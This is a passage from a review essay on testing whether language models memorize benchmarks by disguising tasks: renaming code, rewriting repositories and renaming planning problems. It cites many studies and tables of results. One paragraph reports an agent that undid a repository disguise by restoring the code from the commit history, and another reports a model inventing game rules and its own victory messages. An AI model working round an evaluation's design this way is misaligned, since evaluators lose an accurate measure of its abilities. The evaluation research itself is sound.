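            return top * (last - k) / (last - first)
        else:
            return 0.0
```

With a warm-up of 100 steps, a total of 1,000 and a peak of 0.001, both functions return 0.0005 at steps 50 and 550. Someone who has trained neural networks might still recognize the second function, because the arithmetic is the same.

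Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, call a rewriting semantics-preserving if the new program returns the same value or error as the old one for every input and has the same side effects. Because it is impossible to try every input, they compare the results of a project's tests before and after rewriting. They checked 14 kinds of rewriting against about 43,000 tests from three Python projects, and every test gave the same result. This is strong evidence that the rewritings preserve behaviour, though they could still change behaviour that the tests don't exercise.

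Names are the obvious thing to change, because a model can sometimes rely on a name instead of reading the code. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model asked to predict a program's output saw the method name `binomialCoefficient` and worked out the answer from the textbook formula.

The choice of new names also matters. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, describes studies that used synonyms and others that used random strings, such as `Bq41wD71` for `test_counter`. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also borrows names from an unrelated program. A synonym keeps most of the meaning, a random string removes it, and a borrowed name is misleading.

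### Repairing rewritten bugs

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave seven models faulty Java functions to fix. The bugs came from two collections. Defects4J has 854 bugs from established projects and has been a standard test for years, so models have probably seen many of the fixes. GitBug-Java has 199 bugs from January to October 2023, but the researchers left out 44 that were not confined to a single function.

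They rewrote the faulty functions in nine ways. Three of these rename functions, parameters or local variables, using synonyms that fit the context. The other six change the structure:

- turning `for` loops into `while` loops
- negating a condition and swapping its two branches
- nesting else-if chains, as in the example above
- swapping the two sides of an equality
- swapping the two sides of an inequality
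- replacing `i++` with `i += 1`

Each model received the function, its documentation, a failing test and the resulting error report. It had ten attempts at each version. The proprietary models could propose five fixes per attempt, and the open models could propose one. An attempt succeeded if at least one fix passed all the project's tests.

The table covers the bugs that each model fixed at least once in their original form. The effect size estimates the chance that a rewritten version scores higher than an original one, so 0.5 means no difference.

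| Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change in points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects4J** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 | 0.28 |
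| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 | 0.21 |
| **GitBug-Java** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 | 0.33 |

All seven drops on Defects4J are statistically significant. For some bugs, the drop was much larger than the average. Claude fixed one bug in all ten attempts at the original version and in none of the ten at the rewritten version.

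The way the researchers selected bugs exaggerates the drops, especially for the weaker models. They kept only bugs that a model had fixed at least once, then used those same attempts as the baseline. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing each bug per attempt, and rewriting makes no difference. In ten attempts it will fix about 40% of the bugs at least once, and its recorded success rate on those will average 12.5%. On the rewritten versions it will average 5%. Selection alone would therefore produce an apparent drop of 7.5 points, about as large as StarCoder2's. The bias should be much smaller for Claude and GPT-4o, which fixed most of their bugs in most attempts.

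De Koning and colleagues also tested whether the drops were larger for familiar code. For the four open models, they measured familiarity by the probability the model gave to the original file, much like the familiarity test in MLE-bench. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, the drop tended to grow with familiarity. The rank correlations were modest, from 0.17 to 0.40, and the highest, for StarCoder2, narrowly missed statistical significance. This gives the memorization explanation some support, but for three of the models the drop also grew again for the least familiar code, which memorization can't explain.

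Renaming alone rarely did measurable harm, except to Gemma's performance. Nesting else-if chains did harm most consistently, lowering the success of both Claude and GPT-4o. This is surprising for such a trivial change, since Python's parser, for instance, treats the chained and nested forms as the same program.

De Koning and colleagues conclude that renaming worsens the effect of other changes. For GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, renaming parameters had a significant effect only when combined with a structural change. The evidence is weaker for Claude and GPT-4o, whose effect sizes for nesting were the same with and without renaming. The researchers applied each rewriting wherever it fitted, so they could use nesting only on functions that already had else-if chains. Some of the apparent effect of nesting may therefore come from the kind of function that contains such chains.

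### Whether the rewritten code is simply harder

Rewriting might lower scores even if a model has memorized nothing, because extra nesting makes code harder to follow and an awkward synonym can mislead. As with the reformatted tables, problems that the model can't have seen can serve as a control. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) used such a control in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, where they garbled task descriptions and found that models could still solve only the old tasks.

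GitBug-Java was meant to provide this control, and the stable scores of Claude and GPT-4o on it suggest memorization on Defects4J. Selecting bugs biases the results on both collections, so comparing them is fairer than looking at either drop alone. But the researchers report that these models' training data ran until October or November 2023, so it could have included GitBug-Java's newer bugs. With only 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o, a drop of four or five points could also have gone unnoticed.

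In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They disguised whole software repositories from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in public Python projects that agents have to fix. They made four kinds of change, separately and together. The table shows by how many percentage points each one lowered the score.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
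|---|---|---|---|
| None (issues fixed) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Rewording the issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Renaming files, folders and code | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordering definitions within files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewriting the code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Rewording the issue made little or no difference, as with the rewritten Kaggle descriptions. Renaming hurt the agents most, although it had rarely mattered in the Java study. One reason may be that the Java study changed names only in the faulty function, while Chen and colleagues changed them throughout the repository, so that `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite` wherever it appeared. Another may be that these agents had to find the faulty code themselves, which they do by searching for names. For the two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail,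 over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. In one case, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same fix.

The new names may also describe the code less well, making the project harder to navigate, so some of the loss may be unrelated to memorization. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. This suggests that the disguise does not make issues harder, but the control is small. GPT-5.4-mini fixed only about 19 of these issues, so a loss in the same proportion as on the older ones would have been just four or five issues. The researchers did not report this control for any other model.

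Mahmud and colleagues found smaller effects than Chen and colleagues did. They ran four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs on 54 issues, with 20 attempts at the original code and 20 at rewritten versions. The drop in success rate was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, and never exceeded 6.7 points. Successful attempts often became more expensive, by up to 23% on average. The effects may have been smaller because Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, left file names alone and applied just three kinds of rewriting at a time.

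One of their agents also noticed that the project's latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. An evaluator who disguises a repository therefore has to remove its commit history too.

Agents with tools can handle a lot of rewriting. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 security challenges in which an agent has to extract a hidden value from a program. Averaged over 13 model configurations, agents solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the renamed versions. Most single kinds of inserted code also had little effect, but combining four kinds lowered the success rate to 64.0%.

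A score that stays stable when code is rewritten doesn't prove that a model has memorized nothing. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, trained small models on known programs, had them complete code from its opening lines, and then added dead code or changed names in those lines. The models' completions stayed closer to the original for programs they had trained on than for new ones. A classifier used this difference to tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.95 on another.

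Memorization made the models more stable here, the opposite of what metamorphic testing assumes. The models had trained on the programs for five passes shortly before the test, so their memory may have been unusually strong. But a famous training script also appears many times in public code, so a model might still complete it from memory after light rewriting.

### Functional memorization

A model can also remember what a piece of code does and write it differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorization. They count a function from the training data as functionally memorized if the model's version meets three conditions:

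- It behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its text is clearly different, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences with a maximum of 1.
- A comparison model that has not trained on the same data fails to reproduce the behaviour from the same prompt.

They mostly compared the model with an earlier saved version of itself, from before it trained on the data in question. Both versions received the function's name and inputs, plus some of the code before it, and had to write the rest of the function. A coding agent then prepared ten test inputs, set up or imitated any other software the function needed, and ran the original function and both attempts. It compared return values, errors and side effects such as written files.

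The researchers first selected functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules, because anyone might write the same simple utility. Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of these functions were functionally memorized. One of them contained fixed values for particular cities. The open model OLMo-3-32B organized its version of this function differently, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, yet its output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. The output from the earlier version of the model never matched.

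For OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison would have missed 92.2% of the functions that testing flagged. It would also have raised many false alarms, since 66.9% of the functions with closely matching text behaved differently.

The comparison model is imperfect because the function under test was not the only thing it had not seen. The later model may also be better at programming in general. That could plausibly explain a difference between the models on a common algorithm, but not on arbitrary values attached to cities.

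These findings weaken the case for text-based checks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes such a check and finds that agents' solutions differ too much from the published ones to be verbatim copies, but acknowledges that this does not rule out memorization. The plagiarism check in MLE-bench, which looks for matching runs of code, has the same weakness.

Functional memorization was more common where the training data contained many near-duplicates, which are differently written versions of the same logic. In Python, functions whose behaviour OLMo-3-32B reproduced without reproducing their text had an average of 83 near-duplicates, compared with 14 for functions where it reproduced neither. Standard machine learning code, such as a training loop for a well-known network, probably has many more near-duplicates than most functions, so an evaluator's rewritten copy would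 be one more version of code the model has already seen.

Meeus and colleagues did not directly test whether a model still reproduces a memorized solution after someone disguises the prompt. They left the function's name and the preceding code unchanged, so their results show only how a model can do so from an undisguised prompt.

### Changing what the code has to do

Another kind of test changes what the code must do but keeps the task looking familiar. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to change one piece of logic in a programming task's solution and update the task's wording to match. For example, one task was to convert a number to binary, so the answer for 8 was "1000". The changed version required the binary digits in reverse order, so the answer became "0001". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed the original but failed the changed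 version.

They use the term harmful memorization for cases where a model solves the original, fails the changed task and writes something close to the original solution. To compare models, they multiply two numbers:

Harmful memorization index = average similarity to the original solution × relative drop in accuracy

On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.0% of the originals and 19.6% of the changed versions, a relative drop of 48%. The average similarity was about 0.27, which gives an index of 0.13.

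Four programmers judged 79% of the changed tasks similar in difficulty to the originals, 11% harder and 10% easier. Rewording the tasks without changing the behaviour had little effect. Across five Qwen2.5 models, BigCodeBench scores fell by a relative average of 5% after rewording and 46% after the behaviour changed.

Giving the original solution to a changed task is clearer evidence of recall than scoring lower after renaming. Renamed code can confuse a model and cause many kinds of errors, whereas recall predicts a specific one. For example, if a task asks for binary digits in reverse and the model returns them in the usual order, that suggests it recalled the original solution.

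Even so, the model may have recalled a common convention rather than that specific task, since nearly all code that converts numbers to binary puts the digits in the usual order. Zhang and colleagues say their index can't establish whether a task was in the training data, and one of their experiments shows why. Training Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to some BigCodeBench tasks raised the model's index on the other tasks from 0.07 to 0.18.

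The index also averages similarity over all the changed tasks, including those the model solved. A correct solution to a slightly changed task naturally resembles the original solution, so including these tasks makes it harder to tell how often the model solved the old problem instead of the changed one. A more direct measure would be to run each failed answer on the original task's tests, since an answer that passes them solves the old problem.

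This kind of change is useful for detecting recall, but it creates a new problem instead of disguising a known one.

### What remains in a machine learning repository

Renaming the variables in a machine learning repository leaves many clues to its origin. Chen and colleagues did not change the names of outside libraries. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) goes further and keeps the original sequence of library calls, so that the reasoning stays equally complex. It still renames variables, restructures the code and changes constants.

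Machine learning code depends heavily on libraries, and its numbers can be as distinctive as its names. The table gives some examples.

| Clue | Example | Problem with changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls | The same optimizer, loss and data loader, called in the same order | The agent needs the real names to use the library; it can open any wrapper that hides them |
| Configuration files | Settings such as `weight_decay` and `warmup_steps`, with their original values | New setting names are easy to introduce, but new values can change the results |
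| Layer shapes | 12 layers of width 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as in the smallest GPT-2 model | Saved weights no longer fit, and the model performs differently |
| Default hyperparameters | Average colour values of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, from the ImageNet image collection | Pretrained models that expect these values may become less accurate |

Apparently no one has published a test of whether models recognize a machine learning repository from such clues after its variables are renamed. The layer shapes seem especially hard to hide, because many published improvements apply to a particular architecture. An agent that recognizes GPT-2 from its dimensions could use known ways of training it faster, whatever the variables are called.

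## Replacing every name in a formally stated problem

An evaluator can't rename everything in a machine learning repository, because the code has to keep the names of the libraries it uses. Planning problems, which ask for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, can be renamed completely. Researchers usually write them in a formal language where words like `truck` and `pick-up` are arbitrary labels, so an evaluator can replace every label without changing the problem. Planning is not a machine learning task, but it shows what happens when a disguise removes every meaningful word and nothing else.

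### The same action with and without its names

Blocksworld is a classic planning domain, which means a set of rules shared by many problems. A robot arm moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Here is the rule for picking up a block in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, adapted from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026):

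```
(:action pick-up
 :parameters (?block)
 :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?block) (clear ?block))
 :effect (and (holding ?block) (not (arm-empty))
              (not (on-table ?block)) (not (clear ?block))))
```

The arm can pick up a block if the block has nothing on top of it, the block is on the table and the arm is empty. Afterwards, none of those three things is true, and the arm is holding the block. Here is the same rule with random strings from Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*:

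```
(:action tltezi
 :parameters (?block)
 :precondition (and (jqlyol) (oxtslo ?block) (adohre ?block))
 :effect (and (ivbmyg ?block) (not (jqlyol))
              (not (oxtslo ?block)) (not (adohre ?block))))
```

The remaining words, such as `and`, `not` and `:effect`, belong to PDDL. If the evaluator makes the same replacements in the list of blocks, the starting position and the goal, the new problem is isomorphic to the original. A plan that began with `(pick-up b1)` now begins with `(tltezi b1)`, and anyone with the list of replacements can translate a plan in either direction.

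Classical planners, programs that search for a plan by applying the rules, ignore what the names mean. They solve exactly the same problems before and after renaming, so renaming has not made the problems inherently harder. However, like the logistic regression check on anonymous columns, this result does not show how renaming affects a solver that uses hints in the names, such as `unstack` being the reverse of `stack`.

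Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured how much a language model relies on the names in a problem. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the names replaced. It found valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules when names were replaced. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is uncertain.

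In an earlier test called Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with the original names, 1 with misleading names such as `attack` for picking up a block, and none with random names, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best standard language model solved 62.6% of the original problems, but none of the standard models reached 5% on the renamed ones.

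### What renaming costs newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, found that models have improved a lot since then. The 2026 version of the study includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them before. Some of the problems had as many as 477 blocks.

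Each model received the rules, the problem, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings and repeated the test. The table lists how many problems each model solved before and after the renaming. The second column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro named the domain in its reasoning about the renamed problems.

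| Domain | Named? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | Yes | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes on a grid) | Yes | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | No | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
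| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | No | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| **Total** | | **245 → 231** | **205 → 152** | **157 → 93** |

With every name replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer problems, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer. The strongest classical planner solved 234 problems under either set of names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched that with meaningless names.

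The scores alone understate how much harder the renaming made the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems after the renaming than before.

### Recognition from structure alone

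Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed problems. The model consistently named Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from rules that describe pushing boxes around a grid, even though no word for a box or a push remained.

The model more likely recognized famous domains by their rules than by a leftover name, much as correlations can identify a renamed dataset. The prompt includes a space for the domain's name, and Corrêa and colleagues don't list that name among those they replaced. But if it had stayed in the prompt, the model would presumably have named all eight domains.

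Once the model recognized a domain, it could have recalled a published method for it, but probably not a complete plan for a newly generated problem. In Blocksworld, it often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. This strategy is well known, but it is also simple enough to work out from the rules, so using it doesn't prove recall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 7 of 141 problems (5%) in the domains it never named and 7 of 104 (7%) in the domains it named. If its success had depended on recognizing the domain, it should have lost far more in the domains it never named. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is not reducible to recalling domains. The scores alone would give a reader no reason to suspect that the model had recognized half the domains.

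Recognizing the domains may still have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four domains it named, GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved problems and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%, compared with 17% and 24% on the other four. The four named domains may be harder to solve without names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have avoided a larger loss because it knew what they were. It may also just be better at planning. Two older Gemini models each lost about the same share of their solved problems in both groups, which makes recognition a less convincing explanation.

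The absence of a domain's name from a model's visible reasoning does not prove that the model failed to recognize the domain. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google releases only a summary of its Gemini models' reasoning. A model could also use what it learned from published lift-scheduling problems without writing "Miconic".

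Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld as a problem about a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. The table became a root node, each stack became a branch, and `unstack` became `DETACH_NODE`. Gemini 3 Pro could still find the shortest possible plans. In a test with many target blocks, it began to fail at about 90 in the graph version, but it found shortest plans for more than 100 in the original. When they increased every dimension of the problem together, the model solved larger problems in the graph version than in the original, but it also made mistakes earlier in the graph version.

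Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence of real reasoning rather than memorization. That is less certain because the newer Gemini model could identify Blocksworld from random strings, so Gemini 3 Pro might also have recognized the stacks in the graph.

### When recognition helps and when it doesn't

Kharlapenko and colleagues found a case where a model recognized a renamed problem and also did better on it. They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 300 small Blocksworld problems under 20 different sets of replacement names. With the random strings shown earlier, the model identified the problem as Blocksworld and matched each string to an action. It then used only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas successful solutions under other names typically took 15,000 to 20,000. It solved 65% of the problems, more than with any other replacement set. The researchers did not see it recognize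 Blocksworld under the other names.

They suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. If so, publishing the disguise weakened it, because a model trained on text about Blocksworld with random names may associate any planning problem full of random strings with Blocksworld. An evaluator who reuses a published renaming faces this risk even if the original problem is obscure. However, only one of the 20 sets consisted of random strings, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of recognition from the effect of the strings themselves.

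A model may link a disguised problem to its source and still fail to solve it. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model that was trained to produce plans but had never seen the renamed version of Blocksworld. It tended to answer renamed problems with the original Blocksworld actions, which were useless because they didn't exist in the new problems. The study's optimistic interpretation is that the model had connected the two versions, but it may equally have been repeating what it had been trained to write.

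### Misleading names

If the names made no difference beyond hiding the original, any replacement set would be as hard as any other. QwQ-32B's results show otherwise:

| Names for picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| pick up, put down, stack, unstack (original) | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
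| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

The lowest scores came from names that suggest a coherent but wrong story. In one set, the action for picking up a block is called `release` and the action for putting it down is called `grasp`. In another, the action names suggest a year's work in a garden. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that such connections between the words make it harder for the model to ignore their usual meanings.

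Measurements inside the model suggest how it does so. The researchers tracked the internal values the model uses to represent each action. As the model reasoned, the values for the same action under different names became more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted values from late in successful solutions into the early stages of new ones. The best versions of this intervention raised accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points on average, so the adjustment contributes to success, but the measured effect is small. This gradual adjustment may be one reason renamed problems need longer reasoning.

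In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent replacement names for planning problems, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of these problems with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the names designed to mislead it. The misleading names also lowered the score of o4-mini, an OpenAI model not used in the training, from 93% to 16%.

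The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the misleading names into ordinary words. In a simpler task about walking to an object, it recovered most of the meanings and planned well with the translated version, even for the sets of names that had caused the most failures. The model could therefore work out what the names stood for, but did not reliably do so while planning.

### Choosing labels a model can use

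Meaningless labels avoid false stories, but they can be hard to keep track of. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared three kinds of label by giving models the formal rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, and asking for the exact position after five moves. This also tests rule-following rather than machine learning. The table shows how often each model got the whole position right.

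| Names used | Example, for `cell` | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `cell` | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Numbered placeholders | `term12` | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | `openvessel` | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Random strings | `AoinIj6` | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Dictionary words lowered all four models' performance the most, even though the researchers chose neutral ones. The researchers suggest that the words' ordinary meanings conflict with the rules of the game. Random strings lowered performance the least for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, and had about the same effect as placeholders on the other two. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct positions, every model did better with random strings than with the other replacements, possibly because placeholders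 like `term12` and `term13` are easier to confuse than two unrelated strings.

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild and infer that the models didn't need to have seen similar games in training. But GPT-OSS 120B lost at least three quarters of its correct answers, so the loss is mild only for the stronger models. The inference is doubtful for chess, which a model might recognize from its rules, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized Sokoban.

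Random strings failed completely in a different game. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, put an agent in a vault where it has to open every door, either by searching for the keys or by building a machine that produces them. They invented the game for the study and drew new labels for every episode, so that a model couldn't guess from experience which objects belonged together. They tried three kinds of label on Claude Opus, with 40 episodes for each:

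| Labels | Example | Episodes solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense | `mifkand` | 24 of 40 | The model invented objects and rules |
| Random strings | `5GOSZE6r` | 0 of 40 | The model lost track of what it held |
| Single letters | `k` | 26 of 40 | Neither problem occurred |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the model invented details to match. In one episode, it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then added a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault. It also wrote its own victory messages. The model was often playing a game it had invented, but the score gives little sign of this because it solved almost as many episodes as with single letters. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues used single letters for the rest of their study.

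This result probably differs from the others on random strings because the models had to use the strings differently. In the vault, the agent had to copy eight-character labels correctly over many turns, with at most 1,500 tokens of output per turn. The strings in QwQ-32B's problems had only six lower-case letters, and the model could reason at length before giving a single answer. Single letters are easier to copy, but there are only 26, so a problem with hundreds of objects needs numbered labels or something similar.

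No kind of name is therefore safe for every task. An evaluator who tries only one set of names may mistake the difficulty of the names for the effect of the disguise. On the same 300 problems, QwQ-32B would have looked almost incapable of planning if tested only with the gardening words, and fairly good at it if tested only with the random strings.

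## Restating a known equation-discovery problem in another form

A renamed planning problem has the same structure as the original, so its old solution still works under the new labels. Mathematical problems can also be disguised so that the solver has to produce a different formula from the textbook one. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to equation discovery, a machine learning task whose standard test set consists of famous physics formulas.

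### Finding a formula from data

Symbolic regression is the task of finding a short formula f that fits a table of numbers, so that f(x) is close to the output y for each row of inputs x. *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the loop that most methods based on language models share. The language model proposes a form with unknown constants, such as ax² + b sin x, and an optimizer finds the constants that best fit the data. The program then keeps the best candidates as starting points for the next round.

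PySR, a popular program, mutates and recombines formulas instead of using a language model. It receives only the numbers, not a description of the problem, so it can't reproduce a memorized solution.

The standard test set comes from *AI Feynman* (2019) and contains 100 formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Language models have probably memorized many of them. *LLM-SR* (2024) found that the model Mixtral predicted the text of these problems more easily than that of newly designed ones, and that a search guided by GPT-3.5 often reached a low error on its first pass. Fast success alone would be weak evidence of memorization, since some of the formulas are easy, and *AI Feynman* lists several that Eureqa, an older program with no language model, had recovered from data.

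### Making another variable the target

Shojaee and colleagues disguised the Feynman formulas by changing which variable the solver has to predict. They call the result LSR-Transform, and made it in seven steps:

1. Collect each formula with its variables and description.
2. Choose one of the inputs as the new target.
3. Swap that column of the data with the old output.
4. Solve the formula for the new target with SymPy, a Python library for algebra.
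5. Discard the problem if SymPy finds no solution.
6. Remove any rows for which the new formula is undefined.
7. Have GPT-4o write a new description.

One of their examples is the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², where m is the mass, ω and ω₀ are two angular frequencies and x is the amplitude. Suppose a row of the data has m = 2, ω = 3, ω₀ = 4 and x = 2, which gives E = ¼ · 2 · 25 · 4 = 50. The table shows this row in the original problem and two transformed ones. The last column gives the total count of operators, variables and numbers in the formula, the usual measure of its complexity.

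| Target | Formula | Inputs | Answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (original) | ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x² | m = 2, ω = 3, ω₀ = 4, x = 2 | 50 | 15 |
| m | 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²) | E = 50, ω = 3, ω₀ = 4, x = 2 | 200/100 = 2 | 15 |
| ω | √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²) | E = 50, m = 2, ω₀ = 4, x = 2 | √(25 − 16) = 3 | 14 |

The disguise leaves the five numbers in the row as they were and changes only which of them is the answer.

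The 100 originals produced 471 candidates. SymPy could not solve 53 of them, and Shojaee and colleagues removed another 307 because the new formulas were much more complex than the originals, which left 111. They also say they excluded problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could solve without seeing the data. But the other two filters account for every discarded candidate, so it is unclear whether this one removed any.

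### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Shojaee and colleagues score a formula on numeric and symbolic accuracy. It is numerically accurate if its predictions are within 10% of the true value at every test point, and symbolically accurate if it has the right form, ignoring the constants. GPT-4o checks the form, and its verdicts matched those of human judges on 123 of 130 problems.

The best symbolic accuracy at release was 31.5%, from the LLM-SR method. PySR had the best numeric accuracy but rarely found the right form.

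Several 2026 methods score much higher. *Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) introduced KeplerAgent, in which a language model chooses the settings for PySR and similar programs. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) used a model to suggest starting formulas and useful combinations of variables to PySR. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to build up a library of numerical tools.

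| Method | Language model | Right form | Within 10% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | | |
| LLM-SR | GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 39.6% | – |
| LaSR | GPT-4o-mini | 6.3% | 50.5% | – |
| PySR, default settings | None | 8.1% | 56.8% | – |
| **2026** | | | | |
| PySR, longer search | None | 37.8% | – | – |
| KeplerAgent, best of three runs | GPT-4o-mini | 42.3% | – | – |
| Deliberate Evolution | Qwen3-4B | – | – | 50.5% |
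| InsightSR | Qwen-3.5 27B | – | 80.2% | – |
| Evolved tool library | None while solving | – | 77.5% | 75.7% |

The Deliberate Evolution figure excludes the worst 5% of predictions for each problem, while InsightSR and the tool library had to get every test point right. *AutoSR* (2026) reports formulas equivalent to the true ones on all six transformed problems that it selected, but these results are weak evidence about the other 105.

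GPT-5.5 developed the tools on problems that included LSR-Transform, so the tool library's score needs a large caveat. The model examined failed attempts and wrote the missing tools, which raised the library's score from 6.3% to 77.5%. Li and colleagues checked the tools for formulas specific to the benchmark, but tools can suit a set of problems without containing their answers. Adding a trained language model to operate the finished library left the score at 77.5%.

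With a longer search, PySR, which has no knowledge of physics, found the right form more often than LLM-SR had. The language model's lead in the 2025 scores was therefore partly due to how briefly PySR had searched.

### Lost recall or harder formulas

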